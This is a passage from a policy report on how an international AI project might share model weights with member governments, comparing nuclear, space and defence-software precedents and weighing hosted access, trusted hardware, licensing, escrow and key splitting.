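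The allies gained a voice in nuclear planning and a visible American commitment to defend them. Supporters say this helped keep West Germany from wanting its own bomb. That is plausible, but the effect is hard to separate from that of the treaties forbidding West Germany a bomb and the American troops stationed there. France belonged to the same alliance and still tested its own bomb in 1960, because de Gaulle did not believe an American president would risk New York to save Paris. Sharing weapons does little to reassure an ally with that fear if it still needs its protector's permission to use them.

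### Sealed reactors for Australia

In the AUKUS partnership of 2021, the United States and Britain agreed to help Australia acquire conventionally armed, nuclear-powered submarines. Their reactors run on highly enriched uranium, which could also be used in bombs. The UK government's *Cooperation related to Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (2024), the agreement the three countries signed that August, therefore requires the suppliers to deliver the uranium inside "complete, welded power units". The reactors for the jointly designed submarines won't need refuelling, according to the Australian Submarine Agency's *International agreements*. This means Australia will never have to open a reactor or ask for more fuel to keep one of these submarines at sea.

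Australia will own the submarines and reactors, on strict terms. It may not enrich uranium, make fuel or reprocess spent fuel for its submarines, or use uranium from any other supplier in them. It must keep accounts of its nuclear material and accept IAEA inspections under a special arrangement, though the three countries will keep classified reactor designs from the inspectors. If Australia uses the information it receives to invent something, the supplier owns the invention and Australia keeps a free licence for government use. A joint AI project could apply the same rule to models that a member fine-tunes from its copy.

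The suppliers can still stop transfers or reclaim what they have supplied. Before each transfer, the supplying country must decide that the transfer poses no unreasonable risk to its own security. Any of the three countries may end the agreement with a year's notice. If Australia seriously breaches or terminates it, the others can demand the return of everything they supplied, including the submarines' reactors. Australia could also demand the return of anything it had supplied if the United States pulled out, but that would do little to make up for submarines that had not arrived.

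Australia will know more about its submarine reactors than Areva does about its centrifuges, because a navy has to be able to deal with a reactor fault in the middle of an ocean. The partners may exchange information on how to design, build, operate and maintain the reactors. Only enrichment, reprocessing and heavy water production are excluded. Australia isn't due to receive its first submarine until the 2030s, so nobody has yet had to enforce these terms.

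### Ownership, knowledge, custody and use

In these cases, as with a model, a partner could own a technology without keeping it, using it or understanding it.

| Member | Ownership | Knowledge | Custody | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain in the wartime project | None of the American plants or bombs | The science, but only some of the plant engineering | None | A veto over American use until 1948 |
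| Urenco's three founders | Equal stakes at first | Full | Each held the plants on its soil | Reactor fuel, but no weapons-grade uranium |
| France with sealed centrifuges | Its own plant and half of the manufacturer | None of the classified design | The machines on its soil | Reactor fuel, but no weapons-grade uranium |
| Iran in Eurodif | About 10%, indirectly | None | None | A right to buy fuel, which it never received |
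| Allies in NATO nuclear sharing | The aircraft only | How to carry and drop the bombs | The aircraft only | Only with American consent |
| Australia in AUKUS | The submarines and reactors | Reactors, but not enrichment | The submarines, with sealed reactors | Propulsion only |

Members without custody were the most vulnerable when relations changed. Iran had a contract and shares, and Britain had a veto and a written promise of collaboration, but neither country could use these to make a partner deliver. Britain did keep its scientists' knowledge, which a copy of a model's weights would not have supplied.

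Britain and Iran both built national programmes after partners had shut them out, which supports the warning that a government that is refused a copy of the weights might build a rival model. Belgium, Italy and Spain never got Eurodif's technology either, but they trusted France to supply their fuel and received it, and none of them built an enrichment plant. Exclusion seems most dangerous when the excluded country can build its own programme and no longer trusts its partners to supply what it needs.

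Fuchs and Khan had access because a partner country had given each of them a job. In both cases another member had vetted them, or failed to, and the others learned years later what they had done. Members with copies of a model's weights would depend on one another's vetting in the same way.

### Why uranium is easier to keep track of

Khan took designs and a list of suppliers. Pakistan then had to buy or make precision parts, assemble thousands of centrifuges and learn to run them, which took years and gave other governments a chance to notice. Even good drawings leave out much of the skill of the people who have built the machines. The IAEA experts judged that nobody could gain the experience of some twenty years of centrifuge development in only a few years. A thief who copies a model's weights takes the finished product and, with enough chips, could run it the same day.

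This difference also weakens the case for applying black-box supply directly to AI. If a French engineer had opened a centrifuge, the engineer would have seen how it was built, but France would still have needed a factory to make another. If somebody opens a sealed AI machine and extracts the weights, they can make as many copies as they like, so even one failure of the seal would give away the model.

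Inspectors can also compare the uranium entering a plant with the uranium leaving it. Suppose an enrichment plant takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium, of which 0.711%, or 711 kilograms, is uranium-235. It produces 12.3 tonnes of fuel at 4% uranium-235 and leaves 87.7 tonnes of waste at 0.25%. The fuel contains about 492 kilograms of uranium-235 and the waste about 219, for a total of 711. If the operator hides half a tonne of the fuel, the total is 20 kilograms short. Measurements have errors, so a small theft could go unnoticed, but inspectors can also visit without warning and test dust for signs of higher enrichment. The IAEA experts put the cost of continuous checking at less than a thousandth of the cost of the enrichment.

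No such sum exists for weights, because copying the file leaves the original complete. A right to demand the weights back, like the one the AUKUS partners have, would also mean much less, because a member could return the weights and keep a copy, while Australia can't keep a duplicate of a submarine it has returned. The closest thing to uranium in AI is the chip, a physical object that few companies can make. Inspectors could count a member's chips to learn how much computing it could do, but not which model it was running.

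Sharing weights is less risky than sharing nuclear technology in some ways. Khan's knowledge let Pakistan make centrifuges for as long as it wanted and sell the designs to others, but a thief would not learn from stolen weights how to train the next model. Weights also become outdated faster than bomb designs, since a bomb built to a 1945 design would still destroy a city.

But the same ageing makes a model harder to stockpile than fuel. A country can store several years' worth of reactor fuel, and Australia's submarines will carry all the fuel they ever need. A power station that loses its supplier can typically run for a year or more on the fuel already in its reactor, which gives a board of governments time to meet and find a replacement. Anthropic's customers had no such time after the American order of June 2026. A guarantee of access to AI would need a second service ready to take over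 within hours, run by an operator with advance permission to switch it on.

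## What happened when states shared space technology and military software?

Since the 1960s, Western governments have shared things such as satellite designs, encryption keys and fighter jet software. These resemble model weights more than a centrifuge does, because whoever receives them can copy them exactly and pass them on, and inspectors cannot weigh them as they can uranium. No partner in these projects received anything as complete as a trained model, and most had several reasons for staying or leaving. But in each project some members wanted more than a finished service, and the others had to decide what to give them.

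### What Intelsat's members could learn

In August 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of western European countries set up Intelsat to own a single worldwide system of communications satellites. It launched its first satellite the next year and covered every continent by 1969. Comsat, a private company that the US Congress had created, managed the system. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Hadshar, 2025) describes how European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised their technology was too far behind. They settled for the best terms they could get, including a say in running the system and access to the technology.

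The founders of Intelsat set each country's share of the costs and votes according to how much long-distance telephone traffic they expected it to send. The UK Government's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists shares of 61% for the United States, 8.4% for Britain and 6.1% each for France and West Germany. The permanent agreements (1971) tied investment and votes to each member's actual use of the satellites, but no governor on the board could cast more than 40% of the votes.

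This rule would cause problems for an AI project that also gave members copies of the weights. A member that ran the model on its own machines would use the common service less, so it would pay less towards the next model and have fewer votes on how to build it.

Under Intelsat's 1964 rules, anyone who won a contract to develop its equipment normally had to disclose the inventions and technical data that came directly out of the work. Every member, and any company on its territory, could then use them without paying royalties, but only for Intelsat's own system. The rules excluded everything to do with rockets. If a company needed technology that the contractor already owned, Intelsat would try to get the company a licence on fair terms. Members could also nominate technicians to help assess designs.

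The 1971 agreements let contractors keep ownership of their inventions. Members and their companies could still use these inventions free of charge for Intelsat's satellites and the ground stations that worked with them. They could now also use the inventions for other purposes if they agreed fair terms with the owner. For example, a French company could in principle read about an American invention through Intelsat and then pay to use it in a French satellite.

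In practice, American companies built Intelsat's satellites. COMARA (2025), an association of former Comsat employees, names Hughes, TRW and Ford Aerospace as the suppliers from the late 1960s into the 1980s. The agreements required Intelsat to buy the best equipment at the best price, and to spread contracts among the members only when bids were comparable. American companies had a head start and could draw on NASA's research, so their bids were usually better. By 1972 the United States had provided 52% of Intelsat's capital and received 92% of its contract spending.

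They probably learned less than the rules allowed, since reading a satellite's specifications teaches less than building one. Comsat also did much of the research in its own laboratory at first. It contracted out only 13% in 1968, and raised that to 50% by 1972 only after other members pressed it to.

Intelsat still held together, and it had 77 members by 1970. Its members got reliable satellite links years before they could have launched their own satellites. But the Europeans did not give up on building satellites, and some were already working on one outside Intelsat.

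### Symphonie and the conditions on American rockets

France and West Germany agreed in 1967 to build a communications satellite called Symphonie. According to the French website AAAR (2014), France supported regional networks like this to counter American dominance in Intelsat. The partners also hoped the experience would help their companies win contracts and strengthen Europe's bargaining position when Intelsat renegotiated its rules. They could build the satellite, but Europe had no rocket that could reliably put it into orbit. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, the project's directors asked NASA in 1968 to launch two of the satellites.

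In 1965, President Johnson ordered the United States not to give other countries help that would significantly encourage their own communications satellite systems. NASA replied in October 1968 that it would launch Symphonie for a fee if both sides agreed that the satellites were experimental. Any later regular service would have to comply with Intelsat's rules. The directors concluded that the Americans would launch their experiment but not a commercial successor, so they chose a European rocket, although it would cost more and might not work.

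The American terms also kept changing. In October 1970 a senior State Department official wrote that the United States would launch a European satellite as long as Intelsat did not vote against it. The Europeans took this to mean that two-thirds of the members would have to object. Four months later the same official wrote that two-thirds would have to vote in favour. If all 77 members voted, Europe would now need 52 supporters instead of 26. Intelsat's permanent agreements made its findings on separate satellite systems advisory, but the United States intended to treat them as binding when deciding whose satellites to launch.

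Europe's rocket, Europa II, failed in November 1971, and its backers cancelled it in April 1973. Symphonie's directors then asked both superpowers for a launch, but the Soviet Union could not provide one before 1976. In June 1974 France and West Germany accepted the American conditions, and an American Delta rocket launched the first Symphonie on 19 December, according to ArianeGroup's *Symphonie 1 / 1974*. The two governments had wanted both a launch and the freedom to offer a commercial service afterwards, but they got only the launch.

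By then European governments had decided to build a new rocket, Ariane. They approved it in July 1973. It first flew on Christmas Eve 1979, and in October 1983 it launched a satellite for Intelsat itself. Ariane later took most of the world's commercial launch market.

Historians generally agree that the American conditions influenced this decision but were not its only cause. De Gaulle's France had wanted independence from Washington in most things, and it already had a launch site in French Guiana. Britain, which had much the same experience of American policy, thought a European rocket was a waste of money and preferred to buy American ones. The clearest sign of the conditions' effect is a purchasing rule that the European Space Research Organisation adopted after the dispute. It would use a European rocket that cost up to 25% more than a foreign equivalent, and would drop that limit if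 the United States refused a launch.

The United States was willing to launch Symphonie, but only on a condition that protected its own commercial position. This was enough to make partners doubt whether they could rely on it for the next launch. A joint AI project might want a similar condition, such as a ban on using the shared model to develop a competing one, but the members able to build a competitor would object to it most.

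### One space station, separately owned

The International Space Station has five partners: the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and a group of eleven European countries that act as one. Under their 1998 agreement (English text in the Dutch Government's *Verdrag tussen Canada, Lidstaten van het Europees Ruimte-Agentschap, Japan, de Russische Federatie*, 1998), each partner designs, owns and controls the parts it supplies. The United States coordinates the whole and sets the overall safety requirements.

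The partners therefore needed to exchange much less information than if they had designed everything together. A Japanese engineer attaching a laboratory to an American module needs to know the hatch's dimensions, the power supply's voltage and the forces on the joint, but not how the Americans make the module. JAXA's *Article 19 Exchange of Data and Goods*, the Japanese space agency's copy of the rules on information, follows this distinction. Partners normally hand over data about connections and safety without restrictions. If a partner needs detailed design or manufacturing data for the same purposes, the supplier may mark that data and limit its use.

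A supplier can mark data as commercially valuable or subject to export controls, and can then require the recipient to use them only for its work on the station and not to pass them on without written permission. Partners share classified data only if both sides agree, and the recipient must protect them at least as well as the supplier does. No partner has to transfer anything if doing so would break its own laws. A partner that withdraws must keep protecting the data it received, but the agreement does not require it to return them.

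The space station agreement treats data that a partner sends to the European Space Agency as sent to all the European partner states and the agency's station contractors, unless the sender says otherwise. If a joint AI project had a similar rule, giving a copy of the weights to the European Commission could mean giving them to every EU government. To avoid this, the project would need to state the opposite default, that the weights go only to the Commission unless the sender says otherwise.

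The partners wanted work for their own industries and a place in orbit for their own research, and they got both. A partner that supplies a laboratory keeps the use of it, except for fixed shares that go to partners supplying services such as power. The partner can barter or sell the share it keeps.

None of the five has left. In 2022, after its invasion of Ukraine had wrecked relations with the others, Russia announced that it would leave after 2024, but it later agreed to stay until 2028. The rules on data had little to do with that. Russian engines and supply ships help keep the station in orbit, and American equipment provides most of its electricity, so neither side could easily run it without the other.

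Hosted access is the nearest AI equivalent to the hatch and the power socket. A ministry can build software around a model if it knows how to send requests, what they return and how the model performed in safety tests. This access would be enough for most ordinary government work, but not for a member that wanted to inspect the model's internals for hidden faults or retrain it on secret files.

### Galileo's encrypted signal

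Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, gives anyone with a suitable phone their position. It also has an encrypted signal, the Public Regulated Service, for government-authorised users such as police forces. The encryption makes the signal hard to fake (UK Government, 2018). European governments wanted a secure signal of their own because the United States controls the equivalent, the military signal of GPS.

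The European Union's *Decision No 1104/2011/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) divides control between the EU and its members. The EU owns the satellites and the central security system. Each state that uses the service decides independently who on its territory may use it and for what, according to the UK Government's *Transposition note for Decision No 1104/2011/EU* (2018). A government can therefore give receivers to its border guards without asking the others.

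Each participating state must also set up a responsible authority (Luxembourg's Conseil d'État, 2023). The authority obtains the encryption keys from the EU's security centre, passes them to its users and oversees the security of their receivers. Every state must meet common minimum standards, because one careless state could expose keys that protect the whole service. The EU restricts who may read these standards, and the British government said it could not share the document.

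This solves a problem that seemed very difficult with full copies of a model. Members can choose their own uses and keep them private, and the EU can still stop supplying keys to a state that breaks the security rules or leaves. A receiver can't use the signal without current keys, so nobody has to recover old equipment from a former member's ministries.

Britain's decision to leave the EU shut it out of the secure parts of Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, under rules it had helped to write as a member. A British company had built the navigation equipment for most of the early satellites, and Britain had contributed about £1.2 billion. In 2018 the European Commission said that a non-member could not help develop the encrypted service, and British companies began to lose secure work before Britain left. The EU also moved the system's backup security centre from southern England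 to Spain.

Britain asked to keep its access to the signal and its role in developing it. The EU was willing to negotiate access, as it can with other non-members, but not a role in the secure design work. The British government decided that its armed forces could not rely on a system whose security it could no longer check. It announced plans for its own navigation system, spent tens of millions of pounds studying the idea, and dropped it in 2020, when cost estimates had reached £3–5 billion. Britain still had access to the American military signal, which made a third system hard to justify.

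Secure navigation was a tiny part of Britain's decision to leave the EU, so Britain's refusal to remain a customer is more useful evidence than its departure. Britain could have tried to stay on as a customer, but it refused because it would have had to trust keys, satellites and software that others had designed. Some members of a joint AI project will probably feel the same about a model that they are allowed to use but not examine.

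### Britain and the F-35's source code

Britain put $2 billion into developing the F-35, an American-led fighter, more than any other foreign country. In March 2006 its procurement minister, Lord Drayson, told a US Senate committee that Britain could not buy the aircraft unless it received the technology to operate them independently. The government wanted this "operational sovereignty" so that it could maintain its aircraft, add British weapons and respond to new threats without waiting for American permission.

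Much of this depended on software. Programmers write a program as source code, which people can read and change. Other software translates it into the machine instructions that the aircraft runs. A country that has only the machine instructions can fly the aircraft, but would find it extremely hard to figure out how the program works or to change it safely. British politicians and newspapers treated access to the source code as the test of whether the Americans were serious.

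In May 2006 President Bush and Tony Blair, the British prime minister, announced that Britain would be able to operate, upgrade and maintain the F-35 independently. Lord Drayson, the British defence procurement minister, signed the next stage of the programme that December, saying he had the assurances he needed. In November 2009 an American official who ran the programme's international side told Reuters that no partner would get the source code. Britain evidently had a political promise that it could operate the aircraft independently, while the United States kept control of the code needed to do so.

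F-35 partners instead got facilities for reprogramming the aircraft's mission data, a library of known signals and threats. The F-35 identifies other aircraft and missile batteries by comparing what its sensors pick up with this library, which needs regular updating because adversaries introduce new radars and move old ones. Britain and Australia share a laboratory at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, where their staff use American tools to prepare and test mission data for their own aircraft. Changes to the main software still come through the American-led F-35 programme.

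Britain stayed in the F-35 programme and ordered 48 aircraft in its first batch. It had strong reasons to do so with or without the source code. British companies make about 15% of each F-35 by value, and the Royal Navy was building two aircraft carriers for jets that land vertically, which no other new aircraft could do. So the case doesn't show that a laboratory in Florida is enough to satisfy an ally that has an alternative.

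The compromise later contributed to a delay in arming Britain's F-35s. Britain wants them to carry two missiles from British and European industry, Meteor and Spear 3, but does not expect to have these in service on the aircraft until the early 2030s. Problems with the missiles' development and British contracting were among the causes, but Britain also has to wait its turn in a software programme that serves the United States and many other customers. A member of an AI project that relied on the project for every major change to the model could face a similar wait, even if nobody meant to harm it.

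Turkey fared much worse. It had paid more than a billion dollars into the F-35 programme and made hundreds of parts for the aircraft when the United States expelled it in 2019 for buying a Russian air-defence system. Turkey had formally received its first F-35s the year before, but they were in Arizona for pilot training and stayed there. Its factories gave it some bargaining power, but the programme found other suppliers.

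### Secrets that need regular updates

Of these cases, Galileo and the F-35 are the most similar to AI because in both, the supplier protects digital secrets and users depend on regular deliveries. How long a user can manage without new deliveries varies widely.

| What the member has | What it needs from others | What happens if they stop supplying it |
|---|---|---|
| A Galileo receiver for the encrypted signal | New keys and the satellites themselves | Secure navigation stops when the keys expire |
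| An F-35 at home | Spare parts, new software and tools for updating mission data | It still flies, but becomes harder to maintain and less able to recognise new threats |
| Hosted access to an AI model | A running service | Access stops at once |
| A full copy of the weights | New versions of the model | The copy still works but falls behind |

A full copy of the weights resembles the F-35 more than the Galileo receiver. In March 2025, after the United States had paused military aid and intelligence for Ukraine, rumours spread in Europe that the US could remotely disable allied F-35s. The Pentagon denied that the aircraft had a "kill switch". But a supplier doesn't need one to have power over a user, because an air force that lost its spare parts and mission data support would soon have trouble fighting a capable enemy.

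The comparison with the F-35 is limited because a model's weights are much easier to alter than the aircraft's software. Britain can run that software but would find it very hard to change without the source code, which the United States can withhold. A member would fine-tune the same weights it needs to run the model, so a government that can run an ordinary copy can also alter it. The training code and data are closer to source code, but a member could change the model's behaviour a great deal without either.

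A project that wanted to offer the F-35 bargain would therefore have to create the separation itself. It could seal the weights inside hardware, or keep them on its own servers and let members add their own material. The closest equivalent to mission data would be a library of a member's documents that the model searches when it answers, or a small add-on trained for that member on the project's servers. Either would let a navy add information about foreign ships without receiving the weights. The navy would still have to trust whoever ran the servers with that information, so the laboratory's location matters. A British laboratory in Florida may be adequate for preparing data that Britain is willing to handle on an American base, but governments also want AI for some work that they would not be willing to do on a foreign base.

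Another difference is that Galileo's keys protect a continuous signal. The EU can change the keys, so a stolen key becomes useless when the next one takes over. Model weights are a finished file, so once a member has decrypted and saved them, new keys make no difference to that copy. Expiring keys would work well for hosted access, where the project answers each request separately, and might work for sealed machines that run only with a current key.

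Galileo's division of authority does carry over. Governments decide for themselves who uses the service and why, but they accept common rules on how to guard it. A joint AI project could similarly let each member authorise its own users without giving the project their names. But the project would probably need to know more about what those users were doing than the EU does about Galileo's, because a navigation receiver gives a police force its location, while a frontier model might let it do things that the other members had agreed to forbid.

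### Intelsat as a model for AI

A Forethought report by Hadshar proposes Intelsat as a model for an international project to build AGI. Hadshar argues that AGI would be a general-purpose technology with mainly commercial uses, so Intelsat, which sold telephone links, is a useful precedent alongside the Manhattan Project. The United States could have built the satellite system alone but chose to share control, and both it and its allies benefited. Hadshar doesn't claim that a joint AGI project is desirable, or that the Intelsat model is clearly better than the alternatives.

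The proposal also borrows a voting rule, but the rules on technology are more relevant to sharing weights. Hadshar lists free access to "all inventions, technical data and information" among the benefits of membership. But the 1964 agreement limited free use to Intelsat's own system and excluded rockets.

Even this narrower rule would spread a model's weights widely. Under the 1971 version, members could ask for technical information for themselves or for companies on their territory, and Intelsat had to treat them all alike. If weights counted as technical information, the organisation could not give them to a trusted member and refuse them to a less trusted one. With 77 members, it might have to supply dozens of governments and any company they nominated. The board could depart from the rule in individual contracts, but only in exceptional circumstances. A project that used the Intelsat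 agreements as a template would need to replace this rule before anyone signed.

Intelsat could share so much partly because anyone who read its documents still needed a factory and years of work to build a satellite, and then had to find somebody to launch it. Breaking the rule on permitted use would also have been risky, because everybody could have seen an unauthorised satellite that a company had built using a copied Intelsat invention. A member that received model weights for civilian work could fine-tune them for its intelligence agencies without leaving such visible evidence.

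The exclusion of rockets is the more useful precedent. A rocket that launches satellites can, with changes, carry a nuclear warhead, so the United States shared a commercial technology and withheld the part with the most military value. An AI project could similarly share research results, safety tests and perhaps smaller models while withholding the weights of its strongest model. This would follow Intelsat's example more closely than giving every member a copy.

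Withholding the weights would also carry Intelsat's weakness into the new project. Hadshar names access to the technology and a say in governance as the main benefits for the European allies. Without the weights, members would have less access, and the project would have to compensate with a better service or more influence. The Symphonie dispute suggests that the terms of that service would need to be unusually firm. Europeans tolerated buying American satellites through Intelsat, but some refused to depend on American rockets after Washington attached conditions and then changed them.

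Ariane took more than six years to go from approval to first flight, so Europe had to accept American terms in the meantime. A dissatisfied member of an AI project could act much sooner by downloading an open-weight model, provided the best open-weight models stayed close enough to the frontier.

Hadshar leaves open how an AI project should share useful technology while restricting dangerous technology. One suggestion in the report is to give a small group of founders full access and later members less. This would limit the number of copies and might reassure the countries most able to build a rival. But the founders would still have to agree on whether full access includes the weights. A host willing to share everything else with its allies might still withhold the weights, as the United States did with the F-35's source code.

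## What can a member be given instead of a full copy?

A member that asks for a full copy may mainly want protection against being cut off, privacy for secret work or freedom to adapt the model. A project can provide much of this without handing over usable weights. The options below start with those that give the member the least control and end with publishing the model. A project could combine several options. No joint project has tried any of them with a frontier model, but companies already sell some of the components.

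### Guaranteed hosted access

A treaty could make hosted access more dependable by fixing the member's share of the capacity, the price and the notice it gets before anything changes. Belfield favours this kind of central service because it lowers the risk of theft and misuse. The project can also correct the model for every member on the same day.

But a host state can cut off access despite a treaty, as Britain and Iran learned from their nuclear partners. A guarantee of access is more reliable if some of the machines are outside the host state. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a plan for a project with nine founding countries, would put half of the computing power in the United States and the rest in the other founders' territory. If the eight other founders normally used 60% of the total and the United States shut them out of its half,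 the remaining half could meet about 83% of their needs, and they would have to agree in advance whose work would stop first.

The second half helps only if its operator can ignore the host's orders. The American order of June 2026 applied to Anthropic's foreign users wherever they were, so a data centre in Japan run by an American company would probably have stopped too.

Hosted access is of little use for secret work. It lets members adapt the model to some extent, through add-ons that the project trains on its own servers, much as F-35 partners update their mission data without receiving the source code.

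### A national site run by project staff

The project could instead open a site in the member's country and keep its own staff in charge. The member would supply the building, electricity and guards, while the project's staff would hold the passwords and install updates. Requests to the model would stay in the country, and a dispute elsewhere would not immediately stop the machines.

The United States has done something similar at home. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network, was running OpenAI's o3 model for national security research. Scientists from two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, share the supercomputer, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories*. A developer can evidently supply a closed model to a classified government computer.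 But the company and the laboratory answer to the same government, so the arrangement did not have to withstand a dispute between two states.

With two states involved, either side could end the arrangement. The member's police could send the staff home, and the member would then have a full copy if the weights were on the machines in usable form. The project could withdraw its staff, or the host state could order them to stop work. The June 2026 order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, which suggests that staff of different nationalities might not be able to keep working together.

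Secrecy improves only partly, because the staff could read the member's requests. The member could insist on vetting the staff, but its partners might then worry that it was choosing people who would side with it in a dispute. The site also adds another place from which the whole model could be stolen, although the project can enforce the same security rules there as everywhere else.

### A national site on trusted hardware

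Trusted hardware hides the weights from the people who operate the machine, so the project needs fewer staff on site, or none. It works in four steps:

1. The project encrypts the weights and sends the file to the member, which can store it but not read it.
2. When the member's machine starts, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. Engineers call this attestation.
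3. The project checks the signature and the fingerprint. If the machine is genuine and is running the approved software, the project sends it the decryption key.
4. The machine decrypts the weights inside a protected area that its administrators cannot read, and answers requests from there.

This is black-box supply, like the sealed centrifuges that France runs but can't study. The barrier also protects the member. The project can't read the member's requests as long as the approved software sends nothing out, and the member can inspect that software before using it. An intelligence service would get the machine it wanted, on its own premises and closed to outsiders.

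The member's protection from a cut-off depends on how long its key lasts. If the machine needs a new key at every restart, the project can cut the member off by withholding one, and a power failure during a dispute could have the same result. If the machine keeps its key for good, the project can never recall the model. Expiring keys are a compromise. If each key lasted 90 days and the project sent a new one every 30 days, the member would always have at least 60 days left, which would have carried it through the 18 days of the June 2026 order. But if its partners caught it misusing the model, they would have to wait 60 to 90 days for the machine to stop. An isolated machine would also need a clock that the member could not turn back.

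Companies are already selling such systems. Google Cloud offers its Gemini models on Nvidia hardware at the customer's own site, with or without an outside connection. The Paypers' *NVIDIA teams up with Google Cloud to bring AI reasoning to businesses* describes the system as protecting both the customer's prompts and the model. In April 2026 the cloud company Cirrascale began offering Gemini in this form to public-sector and defence customers, among others, according to TechIntelPro's *Cirrascale Brings Gemini On-Premises via Google Distributed Cloud* (2026). A Cirrascale representative quoted in *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* said that customers get the actual model, on hardware that Google doesn't own.

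These descriptions come from the sellers, but they show that a leading developer is willing to put its weights on customers' premises on these terms. Those customers are presumably less dangerous than a state that has decided to break the seal.

### What the protection costs in speed

Several teams have measured how much this protection slows a model. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) found a modest loss on Nvidia's H100 chip. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found a larger loss on a single H100 and advised operators to start with 15–25% spare capacity. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) came closest to frontier conditions, using a server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips.

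| Test | Model size (parameters) | Chips | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | Not compared here | H100 | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | 7 billion | One H100 | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | 30 billion | One H100 | 17% |
| Asad and Grunseid, well configured | 229 billion | Eight B200s | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid, well configured | 397 billion | Eight B200s | 2–11% |
| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | 8 billion | One B200 | 34–39% |

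(Wang and colleagues give their losses as 17.7% and 21.1%, because they divide by the slower, protected speed. The table divides by the normal speed.)

Asad and Grunseid also explain the wide range. The protection barely slows the chips' calculations, but it slows communication. Each instruction from the main processor to a chip takes about 12 millionths of a second longer, and the chips must encrypt what they send one another. Standard software sends many small instructions and waits for replies, so the delays add up. Better software reduces the delays by bundling instructions. The 397-billion-parameter model lost 11% when each request contained about 4,000 tokens and 2% at 32,000, because the fixed delays mattered less in a longer job. Training on eight chips was 10–13% slower.

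The example government whose officials hand their work to agents needed about 1,740 servers. A 3% loss would add 54 servers, and a 35% loss would add about 940. A member with inexperienced engineers could therefore pay far more for the same protection than one with good engineers.

The largest model tested has less than half as many parameters as the trillion-parameter example. Eight B200s have enough memory for the trillion-parameter model too, but nobody in these tests spread one model over several servers, and Asad and Grunseid expect encrypted traffic between servers to be harder to handle. On the evidence so far, speed is no longer a strong reason to reject trusted hardware for running a large model.

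### Would the seal hold?

The speed tests don't show whether the hardware would protect the weights from a member state. Asad and Grunseid assume the protection works. For their tests, Wang and colleagues switched off Secure Boot, which checks the software a machine loads at startup. Researchers with physical access have defeated some trusted hardware designs. A member state would have that access for years, along with its own laboratories, and a single success would give it a permanent full copy.

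A project could make an attack riskier for the attacker by putting tamper-evident seals on the machines and having inspectors check them. It could also supply sealed machines only to members it would almost trust with a full copy. Such a member would have to break its promise deliberately and at some expense, whereas a member with a full copy might break it gradually because the file was easily available.

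The member also has to trust the hardware. In the systems that Asad and Grunseid tested, two American companies, Nvidia and Intel, supply the chips and the signatures that prove a machine is genuine. A US order to either company could make it difficult to add or replace machines. Members worried about the US government would therefore have shifted some of their dependence from American data centres to American chipmakers.

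Members could also fine-tune the model inside the seal. An intelligence service could train an add-on to the model with its agents' reports without showing them to the project. The project could approve the training program but could not see the data, so it would not know if an interior ministry used the same program to train the model on protesters' messages.

### Transfer to licensed bodies

Belfield's second way of sharing a jointly built model is to send the weights securely to a licensed company or public agency in each member state. That body could fine-tune the model and offer it as a service in its own country. Belfield compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to power stations. An international agency would watch for illicit copies and for fine-tuning that gave the model dangerous abilities.

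*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more commercial version, modelled on the European aircraft maker. The members would share the expensive first stage of training, and a national company or laboratory in each country would then adapt the model to local languages and run it in local data centres. Each of these bodies would own its post-trained model. The policy brief compares them to national airlines, which own and operate their aircraft.

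This gives a member most of the benefits of a full copy, including continuity, local industry and control over adaptation. The project gains a named organisation it can audit, fine or refuse to supply with the next version. A company with other business in the member countries would have a lot to lose by breaking its licence.

However, the company is subject to its own country's law. If its government orders it to hand over the weights, it will probably obey, and it may have to keep the order secret. Belfield's comparison with uranium is weakest here, because inspectors can measure missing fuel but not a copied file. Unless the company uses trusted hardware, its government could get a full copy with a court order.

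Belfield also suggests that the project could sell or transfer its chips to licensed bodies once it has moved on to the next generation. This would help small members that are short of computing power.

### Escrow and the choice of trigger

In escrow, a third party holds something valuable and releases it only if a particular event occurs. Software customers have long used escrow in case a supplier goes bankrupt. A joint project could store the encrypted weights in each member's territory and leave the key with an escrow holder, which would release it if the host cut the member off. Until then, the member would rely on hosted access.

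The hard part is defining the event that releases the key. If the agreement required the escrow holder to release it after a member had gone 14 days without service, and the host issued an order like the one of 12 June 2026, the member would get the key on 26 June. The US government lifted its controls on 30 June, so an 18-day dispute would have left the member with a permanent full copy. A 30-day trigger would have avoided this, but in a longer dispute the member would have had to manage for a month without the model.

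The reason for the cut-off also matters. In June 2026, a simple time limit could have released the weights while Anthropic was still repairing the model's safeguards. If the agreement made an exception for safety, a host with political motives could claim to have found a danger. An independent party would need to judge that claim quickly.

Escrow also requires the project to deposit every new version of the model. Members should check that each deposit works, perhaps by having the escrow holder open it on trusted hardware and run some test questions. Members must also trust the escrow holder, which could lose the key, sell it or give in to pressure from the state where it is based.

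### Splitting a key among several holders

Threshold sharing avoids relying on a single holder. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the best-known method in 1979. Suppose the secret is the number 7 and any two of three members should be able to recover it.

1. The project picks a number at random, in this case 3, and uses it to draw the line y = 7 + 3x. The line has a height of 7 where x is 0, so anyone who knows the line knows the secret.
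2. The project gives each member one point on the line: (1, 10) to the first, (2, 13) to the second and (3, 16) to the third. It then destroys its own record of the line.
3. The first and second members combine their points. The height rises from 10 to 13 in one step, so the slope is 3. One step back from (1, 10), the height is 10 − 3 = 7.
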